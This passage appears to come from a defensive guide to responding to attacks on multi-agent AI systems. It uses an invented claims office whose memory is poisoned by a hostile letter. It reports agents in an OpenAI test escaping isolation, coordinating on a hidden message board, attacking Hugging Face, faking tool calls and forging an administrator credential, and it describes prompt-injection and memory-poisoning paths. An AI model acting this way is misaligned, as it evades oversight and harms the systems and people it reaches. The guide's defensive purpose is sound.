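Rittenhouse and Johnson propose measuring "attack surface minutes", which Help Net Security describes as the time a vulnerability stays exploitable before controls contain it. By that measure, the manual response takes 40 minutes and the automatic one 11. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA also wants faster responses, although its guidance concerns attackers who use AI.

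Automatic containment also costs the office money when the alert is false. The detector in the earlier example produced about ten false alerts a day on the selected runs. Suppose each one froze all of memory for 20 minutes until an analyst lifted the freeze, delaying about 280 runs. If each delayed run costs £1 in staff time and each affected run costs £500 on average, a false alert costs £280 and automatic containment saves £10,000 per real attack. The freeze is worthwhile only if there are fewer than about 36 false alerts per attack. With ten false alerts a day and one real attack a month, there would be about 300 false alerts per attack.

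Hiding a single note is far less disruptive. Even if 5% of runs need that note, only 14 have to wait, so hiding it does more good than harm with up to about 700 false alarms per attack. The office should therefore let software hide notes and hold individual payments, but leave broad shutdowns to people, except in a level 4 incident where waiting could cause more harm than an unnecessary stop.

Automatic shutdowns give adversaries another way to attack. If a suspicious email freezes the memory for 20 minutes, anyone who sends one every 20 minutes, or 72 a day, can keep it frozen continuously. The adversary only has to set off the detector and doesn't have to manipulate any of the agents.

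Text that a stranger can write shouldn't be enough to trigger broad containment measures. The software might require both a suspicious note and an unusual payment that relied on it. Measures triggered by text alone can apply just to that sender's claims. The office could also allow only two automatic freezes an hour, but an adversary might use up both with decoys before starting the real attack. Once the limit is reached, the riskiest payments should need manual approval from staff until someone has investigated. These precautions are based on reasoning, and a team would have to test them on its own system.

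### AIR: response inside the agent's own loop

Software can respond even earlier if it checks each step as the agent works. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, built this into the agent's execution loop, the repeated cycle of planning, calling a tool and reading the result. People write each response rule in three parts:

- Trigger: the tool whose use activates the rule, such as one that runs Python code.
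- Check: a plain-language description of the incident, such as a sensitive file having been copied into an unprotected folder.
- Remediate: what to do about it, such as deleting the copy and confirming that no others remain.

After each tool call, the software selects the rules for that tool. The agent's own model then judges whether an incident described in those rules has occurred, using the latest result, recent context and the current state of the environment. If one has, the agent abandons the original task and follows the rule's remedy with its own tools. It also writes a new "guardrail" rule describing the plan that led to the incident. In later tasks, the software blocks matching plans before any tool runs.

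Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on three types of agent: one that writes and runs code, one that acts in a simulated household, and one that uses a web browser. People judged whether an incident had occurred and whether the response had worked. The following figures include all the incidents in their results.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Remedied | Recurrence prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
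| Code | 567 | 96% | All 122 that could be remedied | 94% |
| Household | 143 | 100% | 92% to 94% | 97% |
| Browser | 47 | 94% | 91% | 91% |

The household figure is a range because two of the paper's tables disagree slightly. The main limitation, shown in the first row, is that the paper treats 445 of the code agent's 567 incidents as impossible to remedy, for example because the agent had deleted a file or posted it online. AIR checks after the tool has run, so it has the same problem with a completed payment. The claims office would still need the default-deny check before the bank tool runs.

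AIR was fast compared with a person. On average, it took 17 to 38 seconds to confirm an incident and carry out the remedy, and another 36 to 94 seconds to write the new rule. However, it made safe household tasks take 44% longer and safe browser tasks 40% longer. To reduce this delay, Xiao and colleagues suggest using simple filters to skip unnecessary checks, or running a smaller model in parallel.

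The household agent succeeded 92% of the time when it followed a rule with a written remedy, compared with 81% when it had to work out its own response. Rules written by GPT-5 had detection rates of 85% to 96%, but some were too vague or too closely fitted to one example, and others required impossible actions, such as restoring a deleted file. People should therefore review model-written rules before use.

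Over three rounds, the guardrails reduced repeat incidents from 54 to 6 to 0 for the code agent and from 67 to 5 to 2 in the household. But each round used the same tasks, so this is weaker evidence about new attacks. The experiment also didn't count legitimate plans that the new rules blocked.

AIR flagged none of 85 safe tasks as incidents, but with so few tasks, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, which would mean nearly 700 false alarms a day at the claims office. The browser agent also failed 27 of its 35 safe tasks for other reasons, so many of those runs may have ended before there was much to check.

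All three tests used single agents. In a multi-agent system, the agent that judges its own step may have been manipulated, and the text that persuaded it to act may also persuade it that nothing is wrong. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the agent's reasoning and propose sending low-confidence cases to a person, but this wouldn't catch an agent that is confident and wrong. The agent also writes the new guardrail, so an adversary might influence which plans the software blocks in future.

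An agent can only repair what its tools let it change. If the planner noticed its mistake, it could stop approving storm claims, but it couldn't remove the false rule from other agents' prompts. One of AIR's sample rules tells a browser agent to delete a phishing email, which would also remove evidence that a SOC needs. A group of agents would be safer with checks that run outside the agent that acted, and a separate program that can copy evidence before it hides notes or holds other agents' actions.

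### The coalition's two playbooks

The Coalition for Secure AI provides sample playbooks for prompt injection and for MINJA, the memory injection attack described earlier. Both divide the response into steps that people or software can carry out.

| Step | Prompt injection | Memory injection |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Scan user input, retrieved documents and agent configuration for known hostile patterns | Watch new memory entries for drift, duplication or suspicious reasoning |
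| Contain | Suspend the user's session, filter the document or disable the agent, depending on where the text entered | Block access to the poisoned part of memory and isolate the session |
| Alert | Send the SOC the details and the trace | Send the response team a memory snapshot, trace logs and the suspected queries |
| Analyse | No separate step | Compare the entry with earlier harmless reasoning |
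| Remove | No separate step | Delete or relabel the entry, and reset or retrain the agent if needed |
| Record | Log the incident | Log the incident |

The storm letter shows why a team needs both playbooks. The prompt injection playbook treats the letter as a retrieved document, so the software filters it, alerts the SOC and logs the event, but note N-3127 would stay in memory. The memory playbook deals with the note and suits this incident better, partly because it sends the evidence with the alert.

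Neither playbook has a step for other agents that have already read the text. Without one, the five unpaid approvals in the claims office would stay in the queue. The office should add a step after containment to list every run that read the letter or any note derived from it, and to hold those runs' unfinished actions. It should repeat the search after ten minutes, because runs that were in progress may have saved new notes.

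The playbooks are also better treated as outlines than as finished automation, because they need some conversion before software can run them. The framework presents them in the format of CACAO, a standard for machine-readable security playbooks, but both use a playbook type and a "decision" step that aren't in the framework's own lists of CACAO types and steps.

### Whom to notify, and with what

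Other organisations may be able to stop the same attack if they hear about it early. The office should send each one the information it can use:

- The model provider needs the model version, the time and the hostile text. It can preserve its logs and look for the same text elsewhere.
- Tool and memory vendors need to know how their product behaved, especially if a default setting let the attack spread.
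- A partner whose agents exchanged messages with the office needs the IDs and times of the messages it should no longer trust.
- Customers need to know what happened to their data or money and what they should do.

Claim files contain private details, which the office must remove from anything it sends to vendors. The Coalition for Secure AI also advises reporting AI vulnerabilities to providers responsibly, which usually means telling them privately before publishing.

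Outsiders may discover an incident first, for example when a repair shop complains that a payment never arrived. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend setting up a channel for such reports. An email address that only the mail-reading agent checks would be a poor choice, because the agent could misfile the complaint if it has been manipulated.

The responsibilities of developers, deployers and users are still unclear. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying them as future work, and ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices. For now, the office should write into each contract how soon the vendor must report an incident and which records it must hand over.

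NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes ongoing sharing of safety information from formal reports to a designated authority. This distinction is useful because a legal report may be due long before the technical explanation is ready.

### Legal deadlines

The main reporting laws can apply to an incident that involves no malware or stolen password. For example, if a manipulated agent sends a customer's file to a stranger, that is a personal data breach even though every account worked normally.

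| Rule | Whom it covers | Main deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisations responsible for personal data, unless a breach is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Organisations in listed EU sectors, such as energy and health, after a significant incident | A warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month later |
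| DORA | EU banks, insurers and other financial firms, after a major incident | First notice within 4 hours of classifying it as major and 24 hours of becoming aware |
| US securities rules | Listed companies, after a material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after deciding that it is material |
| CIRCIA | US critical infrastructure, after a substantial incident | 72 hours, once CISA's final rule is in force |

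The invented office pays in pounds, so it would fall under the GDPR's 72-hour limit, which the UK has kept. An EU insurer would also fall under DORA. The storm note probably wouldn't trigger either duty, since it disclosed no private data and affected about 28 runs. A leak of customer files could trigger both. US organisations also have to check state law, because the Coalition for Secure AI notes that all 50 states have their own breach notification rules.

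Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The EU's 2026 Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet. It may never cover this claims office, because the Act's entry on insurance concerns risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. Lawyers should confirm both points for a real deployment. The postponement doesn't delay the duties under GDPR, NIS2 or DORA.

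### OpenAI's notice to Australia

Notification can also be slow when no adversary is involved. According to Parnes, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents opened files on a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. That is 28 times the GDPR's 72-hour notification deadline.

The comparison is not quite fair, because legal deadlines usually start when an organisation becomes aware of a breach, while the 84 days start with the breach. They therefore don't show how long OpenAI waited once it knew. With Anthropic's false police tip, for example, faster paperwork could have shortened only the nine days after the company discovered what its model had done.

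The whole 84 days still matter to the organisation whose files the agent opened, because until it hears about the access, it may not know to check which records are affected, warn the people in them or fix the weakness. The claims office should therefore track the time from breach to discovery separately from the time from discovery to notice. It can shorten the second period by preparing a first notice that covers what happened, when, which systems and data may be affected, what remains unknown and whom to call. It can send further details as investigators find them.

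## Investigating the attack and restoring the system

While the first notices go out, the invented claims office still doesn't know everything that note N-3127 affected. Suppose staff took the slower course described earlier and hid the note 30 minutes after the alert, by which time 28 runs had read it. An investigator must find out how the hostile text got in, list everything that depended on it, and check that it caused the wrong approvals. The answers determine what staff must remove or undo before the agents restart.

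### The time window and the first hostile input

The time window should run from the last moment the system was certainly clean to the moment containment certainly held. Starting with a wide window and narrowing it using the records is safer, because a window that starts too late leaves out the beginning of the attack. The document retriever saved N-3127 at 14:00 on Monday, but the claimant's letter that led to it had been in the archive for 11 weeks, and any run in those weeks could have opened the letter. The retrieval records show that none did before Monday afternoon, so the window can start then. It ends at 14:55, when staff hid the last note derived from N-3127.

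The analyst has already traced the first seven wrong approvals back to the letter, and the investigator should trace the rest. If most of them lead to the letter but two lead to an email, the office has a second entry point to close.

### Following the note forward

To search forward, the investigator starts a list with the letter, then adds every run that read something on the list and every message, note, credential and action that those runs produced. The investigator repeats this until a pass adds nothing new. The search should include tool calls that the software refused. These calls did no harm, but they can reveal what a manipulated agent was trying to do. Under the October 2026 key practices, operators should also preserve them, according to Green's account in the National Law Review.

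| Item | Runs that read it | New notes from those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant's letter | 1, by the retriever | 1 (N-3127) |
| N-3127 | 28 | 6 |
| The six derived notes | 9 that had not read N-3127 | 0 |

The investigator has already examined the retriever's run, which leaves 37 runs to review (28 + 9). Deleting N-3127 alone would leave six poisoned notes in memory, and the system would keep retrieving them for later storm claims. One of the six might read, "Roof claim approved without inspection, as usual for small storm claims." This note doesn't mention N-3127 or copy its wording, so a text search would probably miss it.

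The planner approved 33 of the 37 claims without an inspection report and asked for a report in the other four. A search for wrong approvals would miss those four runs, whose messages and letters may still repeat the false rule. The office paid 12 of the 33 approved claims before staff put the other 21 on hold.

The investigator should also check the graph against the bank's and mail server's own records for the same 55 minutes, in case an action bypassed the recording.

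### Replaying a run with the note removed

A link in the graph means that the note was in the planner's prompt, which doesn't prove that the note changed the planner's decision. To test that, the investigator can replay the run:

1. Rebuild the prompt, memory, instructions and model version as they were on Monday.
2. Replace the live tools with recorded answers, so that the replay can't pay anyone.
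3. Run the claim repeatedly with the note in place and repeatedly without it.
4. Compare how often the planner approves.

The investigator needs to repeat each replay because the planner may decide the same claim differently each time. For example, one of the nine later runs, which read only a derived note, handled a claim that included clear photographs of the damage, and the planner occasionally approves such claims without a report anyway. The investigator might replay this run once with the note and get an approval, then once without it and get a refusal. If the planner approves half of such claims regardless of the note, that pair of results would occur by chance a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5).

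Ten replays of each kind are much more informative. Suppose the planner approves seven times with the note and once without it. If the note made no difference, at least seven of the eight approvals would fall in the group with the note only about 1% of the time. The note therefore probably matters, although it doesn't determine the outcome every time.

The investigator also needs to run enough replays before trusting a clean result. If the planner never approves the claim in 20 replays without the note, its true approval rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). If a hostile invoice fools the mail reader one time in five, the investigator needs 14 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

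Removing poisoned notes one at a time can hide their effect. If the memory software always returns ten notes, deleting N-3127 brings in the next most similar one, which may be a derived note with the same rule. An agent that read two poisoned notes might also approve the claim with either one removed, so the investigator could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The test should replace all seven poisoned notes at once with harmless notes of similar length. The investigator can then restore the poisoned notes one at a time to see which are sufficient to cause the approval.

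Replays also diverge from the original run. If the planner requests a document it didn't request on Monday, there is no recorded response to return. The investigator can limit this by replaying only the planner's decision step, but that misses effects that build up over several steps. The office's model provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model. Running all 37 claims 20 times is otherwise practical, since 740 runs are less than an hour's normal work for the office.

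Asking the planner why it approved the claim is much quicker, but its answer is weak evidence, and Parnes advises treating such accounts only as assertions. Reasoning recorded during the run is more useful than an explanation produced afterwards because it may suggest which input to remove first. It still needs to be tested, because the planner might write "the claim is small and the photographs are clear" even if it would have refused the claim without the note.

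### The Hugging Face reconstruction

The largest public reconstruction of many agents' conduct concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test carried out the attack, and no outside manipulator caused it. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

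Hugging Face, the victim, began with the fewest records. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. It later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days from logs on a code sandbox that the attackers had used, in an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). From these actions, Hugging Face inferred that "the agent" was trying to steal the test's solutions.

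METR had the agents' transcripts and reached a different conclusion on both points. The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and many already believed their tasks had no solution. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that the review also replaced an earlier account that described one or two attackers. A victim's logs can show what happened to its systems, but an investigator may need the operator's records to learn how many agents took part and what they were trying to do.

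OpenAI ran its own investigation and brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Separately, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most of these entries were fragments of files, and reassembling them left about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

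The investigators first had to determine how much of the activity their records covered. OpenAI initially gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a random sample of messages, METR found 15 that concerned the attack and could trace only three of them to an agent in the set. A larger check by OpenAI indicated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, chosen by a simple search for use of the message board. With these, METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that posted them and found the likely agent for another six.

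Investigators who select records by the harm they already know about will miss agents that took part in the attack in other ways. They can find more of these agents by selecting records by the channel the agents shared, such as a message board or a memory note. They can then test the selection on a random sample of records to estimate what it still misses.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. METR looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for instance by running a date command, and estimated the times in between. When it tested this method by hiding known times and predicting them, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes. But most of the tests covered periods where known times were close together, and the worst prediction was about nine hours off. A team that records the time of every event, as recommended earlier,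 doesn't need to make these uncertain estimates.

Nobody could read all of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). METR used agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search the whole set 12 times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts. More agents followed up the results, and people read selected passages. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided.

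Those analysis agents are a serious weakness in the evidence. They left a large amount of data out of one early chart and invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had written a harmless-looking description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the analysis didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. The October key practices recommend having people verify key facts and having models from other families cross-check the analysis, which would reduce this risk.

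The records were also imperfect. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but more careful fakes would have been harder to spot. Most transcripts also had short gaps. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR saw no successful edits to the board and thought significant changes were unlikely.

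OpenAI set the dates for the review, and OpenAI and METR agreed on the seven questions it would address. The review did not cover the agents' earlier message boards, in use since May, or their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. METR stands by its findings and says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting.

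Why the models behaved this way is still largely unknown. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The claims office has a much easier task, because people can review its 37 runs in about 12 hours, at 20 minutes each, without relying on AI analysts.

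### Containment is not recovery

OpenAI had contained an earlier incident in the same environment days before. On 5 July its responders found that agents had compromised an internal software service. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days the company also fixed the weaknesses it had found, and it resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages for one another.

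The July measures stopped the activity that responders could see. But OpenAI says its incident leaders didn't yet recognise the message board or its significance, although on 27 June on-call staff had linked suspicious activity to a message board. It also says the research model behind most of the later activity had trained while an earlier message board was available. The model may have learned to look for such channels, and if so, cleaning the server would not have removed that behaviour.

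In the claims office, the model hasn't changed, so the lasting effects are in memory, in authority already granted and in the outside world. Hiding the seven notes and holding payments are only temporary fixes. If staff lifted both measures on Tuesday morning, the planner would read the notes again and the payments agent would pay 21 claims that nobody had properly approved.

### Rolling memory back or repairing it selectively

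Staff can restore shared memory from a backup or remove only the poisoned notes. Suppose the office saves 4,000 notes a day at an even rate and makes a backup at 02:00. Restoring that backup at 14:55 on Monday would erase the notes saved since then, about 2,150 of them.

| | Rollback to 02:00 | Selective repair |
|---|---|---|
| Notes removed | About 2,150 | 7 |
| True information lost | Nearly everything saved since the backup | Any true details in the seven notes, unless staff rewrite them |
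| What staff must know | When the first false note appeared | Every note that depended on it |
| How it can fail | The backup already contains a false note | A derived note with an incomplete source record stays in memory |

Rollback discards roughly 300 notes for every poisoned one. If the attack had gone unnoticed for four days, rollback would have discarded 16,000 notes. It also deletes the agents' notes about letters the office has sent and payments it has made since 02:00, so the agents may promise or request the same payment again. This makes it essential that software may pay each claim only once. Staff must also repeat any corrections they made to memory after the backup.

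Selective repair keeps nearly all of this but depends on complete source records. If one note in 20 has an incomplete list of sources, there is a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one of the six derived notes does, and the forward search could miss it. Staff should copy each poisoned note to the evidence store before deleting it. They should also delete it from the search index and any saved summaries. If a note also contains something useful, such as the date of a roof repair, a person can rewrite it from the claim file. The agent that wrote the note shouldn't rewrite it from its own earlier text.

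The office can combine the two methods by restoring the 02:00 backup, then putting back every later note whose record of sources is complete and does not lead to the letter or any of the 37 runs. A note with an incomplete record stays out until someone has checked it. About 110 notes would need checking, which would take less than four hours at two minutes each. That is probably worth the effort if the attack is discovered quickly. After a month, about 6,000 notes would need checking, and selective repair might be the only practical choice.

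These comparisons use invented numbers, and there are few published measurements to check them against. Yang and colleagues name recovery as one of the key challenges for defending groups of agents, and point out that how a system stores its state determines whether anyone can later trace, revoke or repair what agents derived from it. The remedy rates for AIR, the response system described earlier, don't supply the missing measurements. They measure how well a single agent undid the effects of its own latest step, while the claims office has to clean up notes that several agents wrote and read across dozens of runs.

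Recovery is probably the least tested part of this research because it is awkward to test. An experiment on attacks can stop when the attack succeeds, and one on detectors can stop when the software blocks the attack. To test a repair, researchers have to let the attack spread, repair the system and run it long enough to see whether the attack returns. They also need a complete list of what the attack affected, or a repair that missed something may look successful. They have to count the true information that the repair destroyed as well, since deleting all memory would otherwise get a perfect score.

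### Revoking authority and correcting outside actions

Delegation tokens from the 37 runs lasted only five minutes, so they have all expired. The 21 claim records still marked "approved" are more dangerous, because the payments agent treats that status as permission to pay and will get a fresh token when the hold is lifted. Staff have to reset those claims to "awaiting inspection" before anyone lifts the hold. They should also look for scheduled payments and for any permission that an affected run passed to another program.

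Credentials that an agent created or could have copied need the same attention. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a test in which another OpenAI model found signing-key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to make itself a new administrator credential. A signing key lets its holder issue credentials that other systems accept as genuine. Revoking the earlier agents' credentials would not have prevented this, so the operator also has to replace the signing key and make systems reject everything signed with the old one.

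Some outside actions can't be undone, and others shouldn't be. Most of the 12 customers the office has already paid probably had real storm damage, and demanding the money back would punish them for an attack on their insurer. The office can still arrange inspections and try to recover only the payments they don't support. The 21 customers on hold may have received letters promising payment, so they need a second letter explaining the delay. If the attack had disclosed private data, the office could only warn the customer, help limit the damage and ask the recipient to delete the data.

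### Fixing the entry point and testing the repair

The letter is still in the archive, so if the retriever opens its file again, it may save the same instruction under a new note number. The office should keep the original as evidence, give agents a copy without the hidden text, and search the archive for similar text and other letters from the same sender.

That removes one letter, but the retriever can still turn any stranger's text into office policy. The retriever needs the same restriction the office considered earlier for the mail reader, which was to take away its permission to write shared notes and give it a form with fixed fields. The office could also let only staff save notes about when a claim needs an inspection.

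Next, the team tests the repaired copy of the system with the original letter and then with variants. It might reword the instruction, move it to an email attachment, aim it at windscreen claims, or split it between two letters in one file. Variants matter because a filter that recognises Monday's wording could block the original letter and nothing else.

The number of tests a repair needs depends on how it works. Ordinary software should block the retriever from writing a shared note every time, so a few attempts through each available route will show whether the restriction works. Whether the planner ignores hostile text is partly a matter of chance, so even if it does so in 60 out of 60 trials, its true failure rate could still be almost 5%. A repair that relies on software to block an action is therefore easier to verify, and it is also harder to manipulate.

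### Checks before restart

The October key practices cover uninstructed actions, but their checks before restart apply just as well to manipulated agents. Green lists them in the National Law Review:

- Rebuild from verified copies of the model weights, the software around the model, the container images and the tool configurations.
- Patch or report any vulnerability that the agent exploited.
- Confirm that monitors, logs, limits on outgoing connections, shutdown mechanisms and permission restrictions all work.
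- Verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions.
- Document the decision to restart and the remaining risk that the organisation accepts, and prepare an after-action report.

Her list of things to rebuild doesn't include shared memory, so the claims office has to add it. Unlike the investigator's replay, the one in this list tests whether the new controls stop Monday's recorded actions, so the planner's changeable behaviour doesn't affect the result. The replay can't show what the planner would do next if a control refused its first attempt, which is a reason to run the live tests as well.

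The agencies add that recovery from an incident during training must not reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or make that behaviour harder to detect later. If the claims office ever trains a model on records of its own work, it should leave the 37 runs out of the training data. Otherwise, the model may learn to approve storm claims without inspections even though the notes are gone.

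The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends validating performance and compliance before redeployment. A planner that refuses every storm claim would pass all the security tests, so the team should also test it on ordinary claims and check that honest customers still get paid.

The office can then restart in stages:

1. The repaired agents process a day of recorded claims on a test copy, with no connection to the bank or the mail server.
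2. They handle live claims other than storm damage, and staff release every payment.
3. They handle storm claims too, and staff check each decision before it takes effect.
4. The agents go back to paying small claims by themselves, with the new rules and alerts in place.

Each stage needs a condition for moving on and a condition for going back. For the third stage, the office might require 300 storm claims in a row without a wrong approval, which would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. At about 1,000 storm claims a day, that many would arrive in just over seven hours, but checking them at two minutes each would take ten hours of staff time. A new note containing the false rule, or any approval that relied on such a note, should send the office back to the investigation.

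According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies want operators to resume work only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. In the claims office, the written decision might record that the team removed seven poisoned notes and that a person checked 110 others with incomplete sources. It might also record that a hostile letter can still influence the decision on its own claim. The managers can accept that last risk for claims under £1,000 and require a person's approval above that amount.

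## Testing, drills, staffing and measures between incidents

The managers decided to restart the invented claims office based on tests of the system as it was that week. A month later, the model provider may release a new version, a developer may give the planner another tool, and the analyst who handled the storm letter may leave. The team therefore needs to check regularly whether the controls still work and whether its people can still use them.

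### A routine for the claims office

| When | Work |
|---|---|
| Every day | Review alerts and refused tool calls. Compare the running agents and active credentials with the inventory. Match payments to the bank's list. Run a few fixed test claims. |
| Every week | Read 30 randomly chosen runs. Renew or revoke credentials that expire within two weeks. Trigger one of the five stop controls on a test copy. |
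| Every quarter | Attack the whole system on a test copy. Hold a tabletop exercise. Restore the shared memory from a backup. Trigger one stop control on the live system at a quiet hour. |
| Before every change | Update the inventory, rescore the attack scenarios and repeat the tests that the change affects. |

When an agent's key expires, the agent stops and someone soon complains. An expired key in the recording software is more dangerous, because the agents may keep working without leaving any records. The collector should raise an alert when events stop arriving. At 14 runs a minute, even five minutes without events is clearly a fault.

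The 30 random runs are unlikely to reveal an attack. If 2 runs in 20,000 are manipulated, the sample has a 0.3% chance of including one. Reading them is still worthwhile because staff learn what normal work looks like and which records have missing fields.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding tabletop exercises every quarter, rotating the scenarios, and timing staff as they practise containment and recovery. It offers no evidence for the quarterly interval, and an office that changes its agents every week may need exercises more often.

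### Retesting after a change

A provider's model update can invalidate test results even if nothing else in the office changes. The new model may follow instructions that the old one ignored. It may also write longer notes or call tools in a different order, so a detector trained on the old model's behaviour raises false alerts or misses real attacks.

Old results can be a poor guide to how a model will behave. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) studied AI systems that read security logs by comparing a simulator built from earlier published findings with a real model, GPT-4o-mini. The simulator predicted that text telling the model to ignore its instructions would make it label 92% of attacks as harmless, but the real model never did so. For another kind of hostile text, the simulator predicted that the manipulation would succeed 95% of the time when the model summarised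 logs, and the real figure was 96%. The experiment didn't compare two versions of one model, but a SOC that relies on last year's test results makes a similar mistake, because it can't tell which of them still hold.

Other changes need narrower tests.

| Change | What may go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent obeys different text, and its normal behaviour shifts | All attack tests, baselines and false-alert measurements |
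| Standing instructions | A new sentence makes an agent trust something it used to question | Attacks on that agent and on those it can influence |
| Tool or tool description | The agent can do new harm with its existing access | Tool-call rules and the stop control for that tool |
| Link between agents | Outside text reaches an agent that was previously out of reach | The search for attack paths, and an attack on each new path |
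| Memory search | A poisoned note appears in more runs | Memory attacks and recovery |

The office should request an exact model version, because a provider may switch to a new model while keeping the same general name. The daily test claims are a backup. If their results suddenly shift, somebody should ask the provider what changed. Before switching models, the team can run the new one on a day of recorded claims to measure its false-alert rate.

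As with testing a repair, a few trials aren't enough to show whether a new model behaves differently from the old one. If the old model never obeyed a hostile letter and the new one obeys it 5% of the time, ten trials will miss the change about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

AWS's *Agentic security* recommends "living baselines" that adapt as agents evolve. These save work, but an attacker could exploit them by diverting one payment a day, then two, then three, until the theft falls within the baseline. The team can reduce this risk by also keeping a fixed baseline and replacing it only after an approved change.

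### Attack tests on the whole system

A useful attack test starts from an entry point that a real adversary could use. For the claims office, this means sending emails and attachments as a claimant. Some of the laboratory experiments described earlier skipped this step and overwrote an agent's instructions directly.

The tester then follows the whole path to the harm. The test copy needs the live system's model version and permissions, a realistic memory, and an imitation bank and mail server at the end of the path. It should have no live credentials, because agents can get out of test environments, as AI companies' agents did in 2026. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends basing red-team exercises (staged attacks by people playing the adversary) on techniques in MITRE ATLAS. But a tester who tries those techniques one at a time will miss attacks that need several agents.

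The tester must also be able to adapt. Adaptive attackers defeated all 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tried, so testing with a fixed list of hostile phrases would make the office look safer than it is. Pandey and Bhujang warn against testing only with "ignore previous instructions", one of the easiest attacks for their model to reject. The tester might see only what a claimant sees, such as replies and payments, in the first round, but should know how the defences work in the second.

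Detection, containment and recovery need separate scores. If the SOC doesn't notice an attack within an hour, the tester tells the analysts about it so that they can still practise containment and recovery. Here is an invented result from 40 attempts.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Prevention | Hostile text got past the first agent 12 times, and one private letter reached the imitation mail server |
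| Detection | Analysts noticed 9 of the 12 without help, after a median of 14 minutes |
| Containment | They stopped the spread within ten minutes in 10 of the 12 |
| Recovery | They found 22 of the 31 notes that repeated the tester's text |

By the usual measure, the attack succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts (2.5%), but staff left 29% of the false notes in memory. The office should work on its source records before buying another detector.

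One senior person outside the analysts' shift should know about an unannounced test and be able to stop it, or the office might report the simulated breach to a regulator as real. That person also keeps a list of the hostile texts used in the test. Including a label such as "test" in the texts would make them easier to remove, but the agents or detectors might react to the label.

### What tabletop exercises can do

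In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an incident as a facilitator reveals new events. *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two that CISA has run on AI security incidents. In the first, in June 2024, more than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours on a simulated attack involving an AI system, according to CISA. In the second, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft playbook for sharing information. CISA says about 150 specialists across the two exercises helped shape the final version.

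The main reported benefit of the first exercise was that CISA learned whom to contact at companies during an AI incident, and the companies learned whom to contact in government, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Participants also discussed possible new threats. These accounts are participants' impressions and don't show that anyone later handled a real incident faster. An office can easily check for the same benefit by asking whether staff have a working night-time number for the model provider.

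In-Q-Tel, a US non-profit that invests in technology for intelligence agencies, uses a shorter format. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes 60-minute role-plays about fictional AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool while officials are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. An hour is short enough for lawyers and managers to attend every quarter.

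That scenario has no attacker, and neither did 95% of the 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 that In-Q-Tel analysed in 2021. The sample predates today's agents and is weak evidence of their current risks, but it is a good reason to include an ordinary malfunction in the rotation, so that staff don't learn to blame an adversary every time.

### One exercise for the claims office

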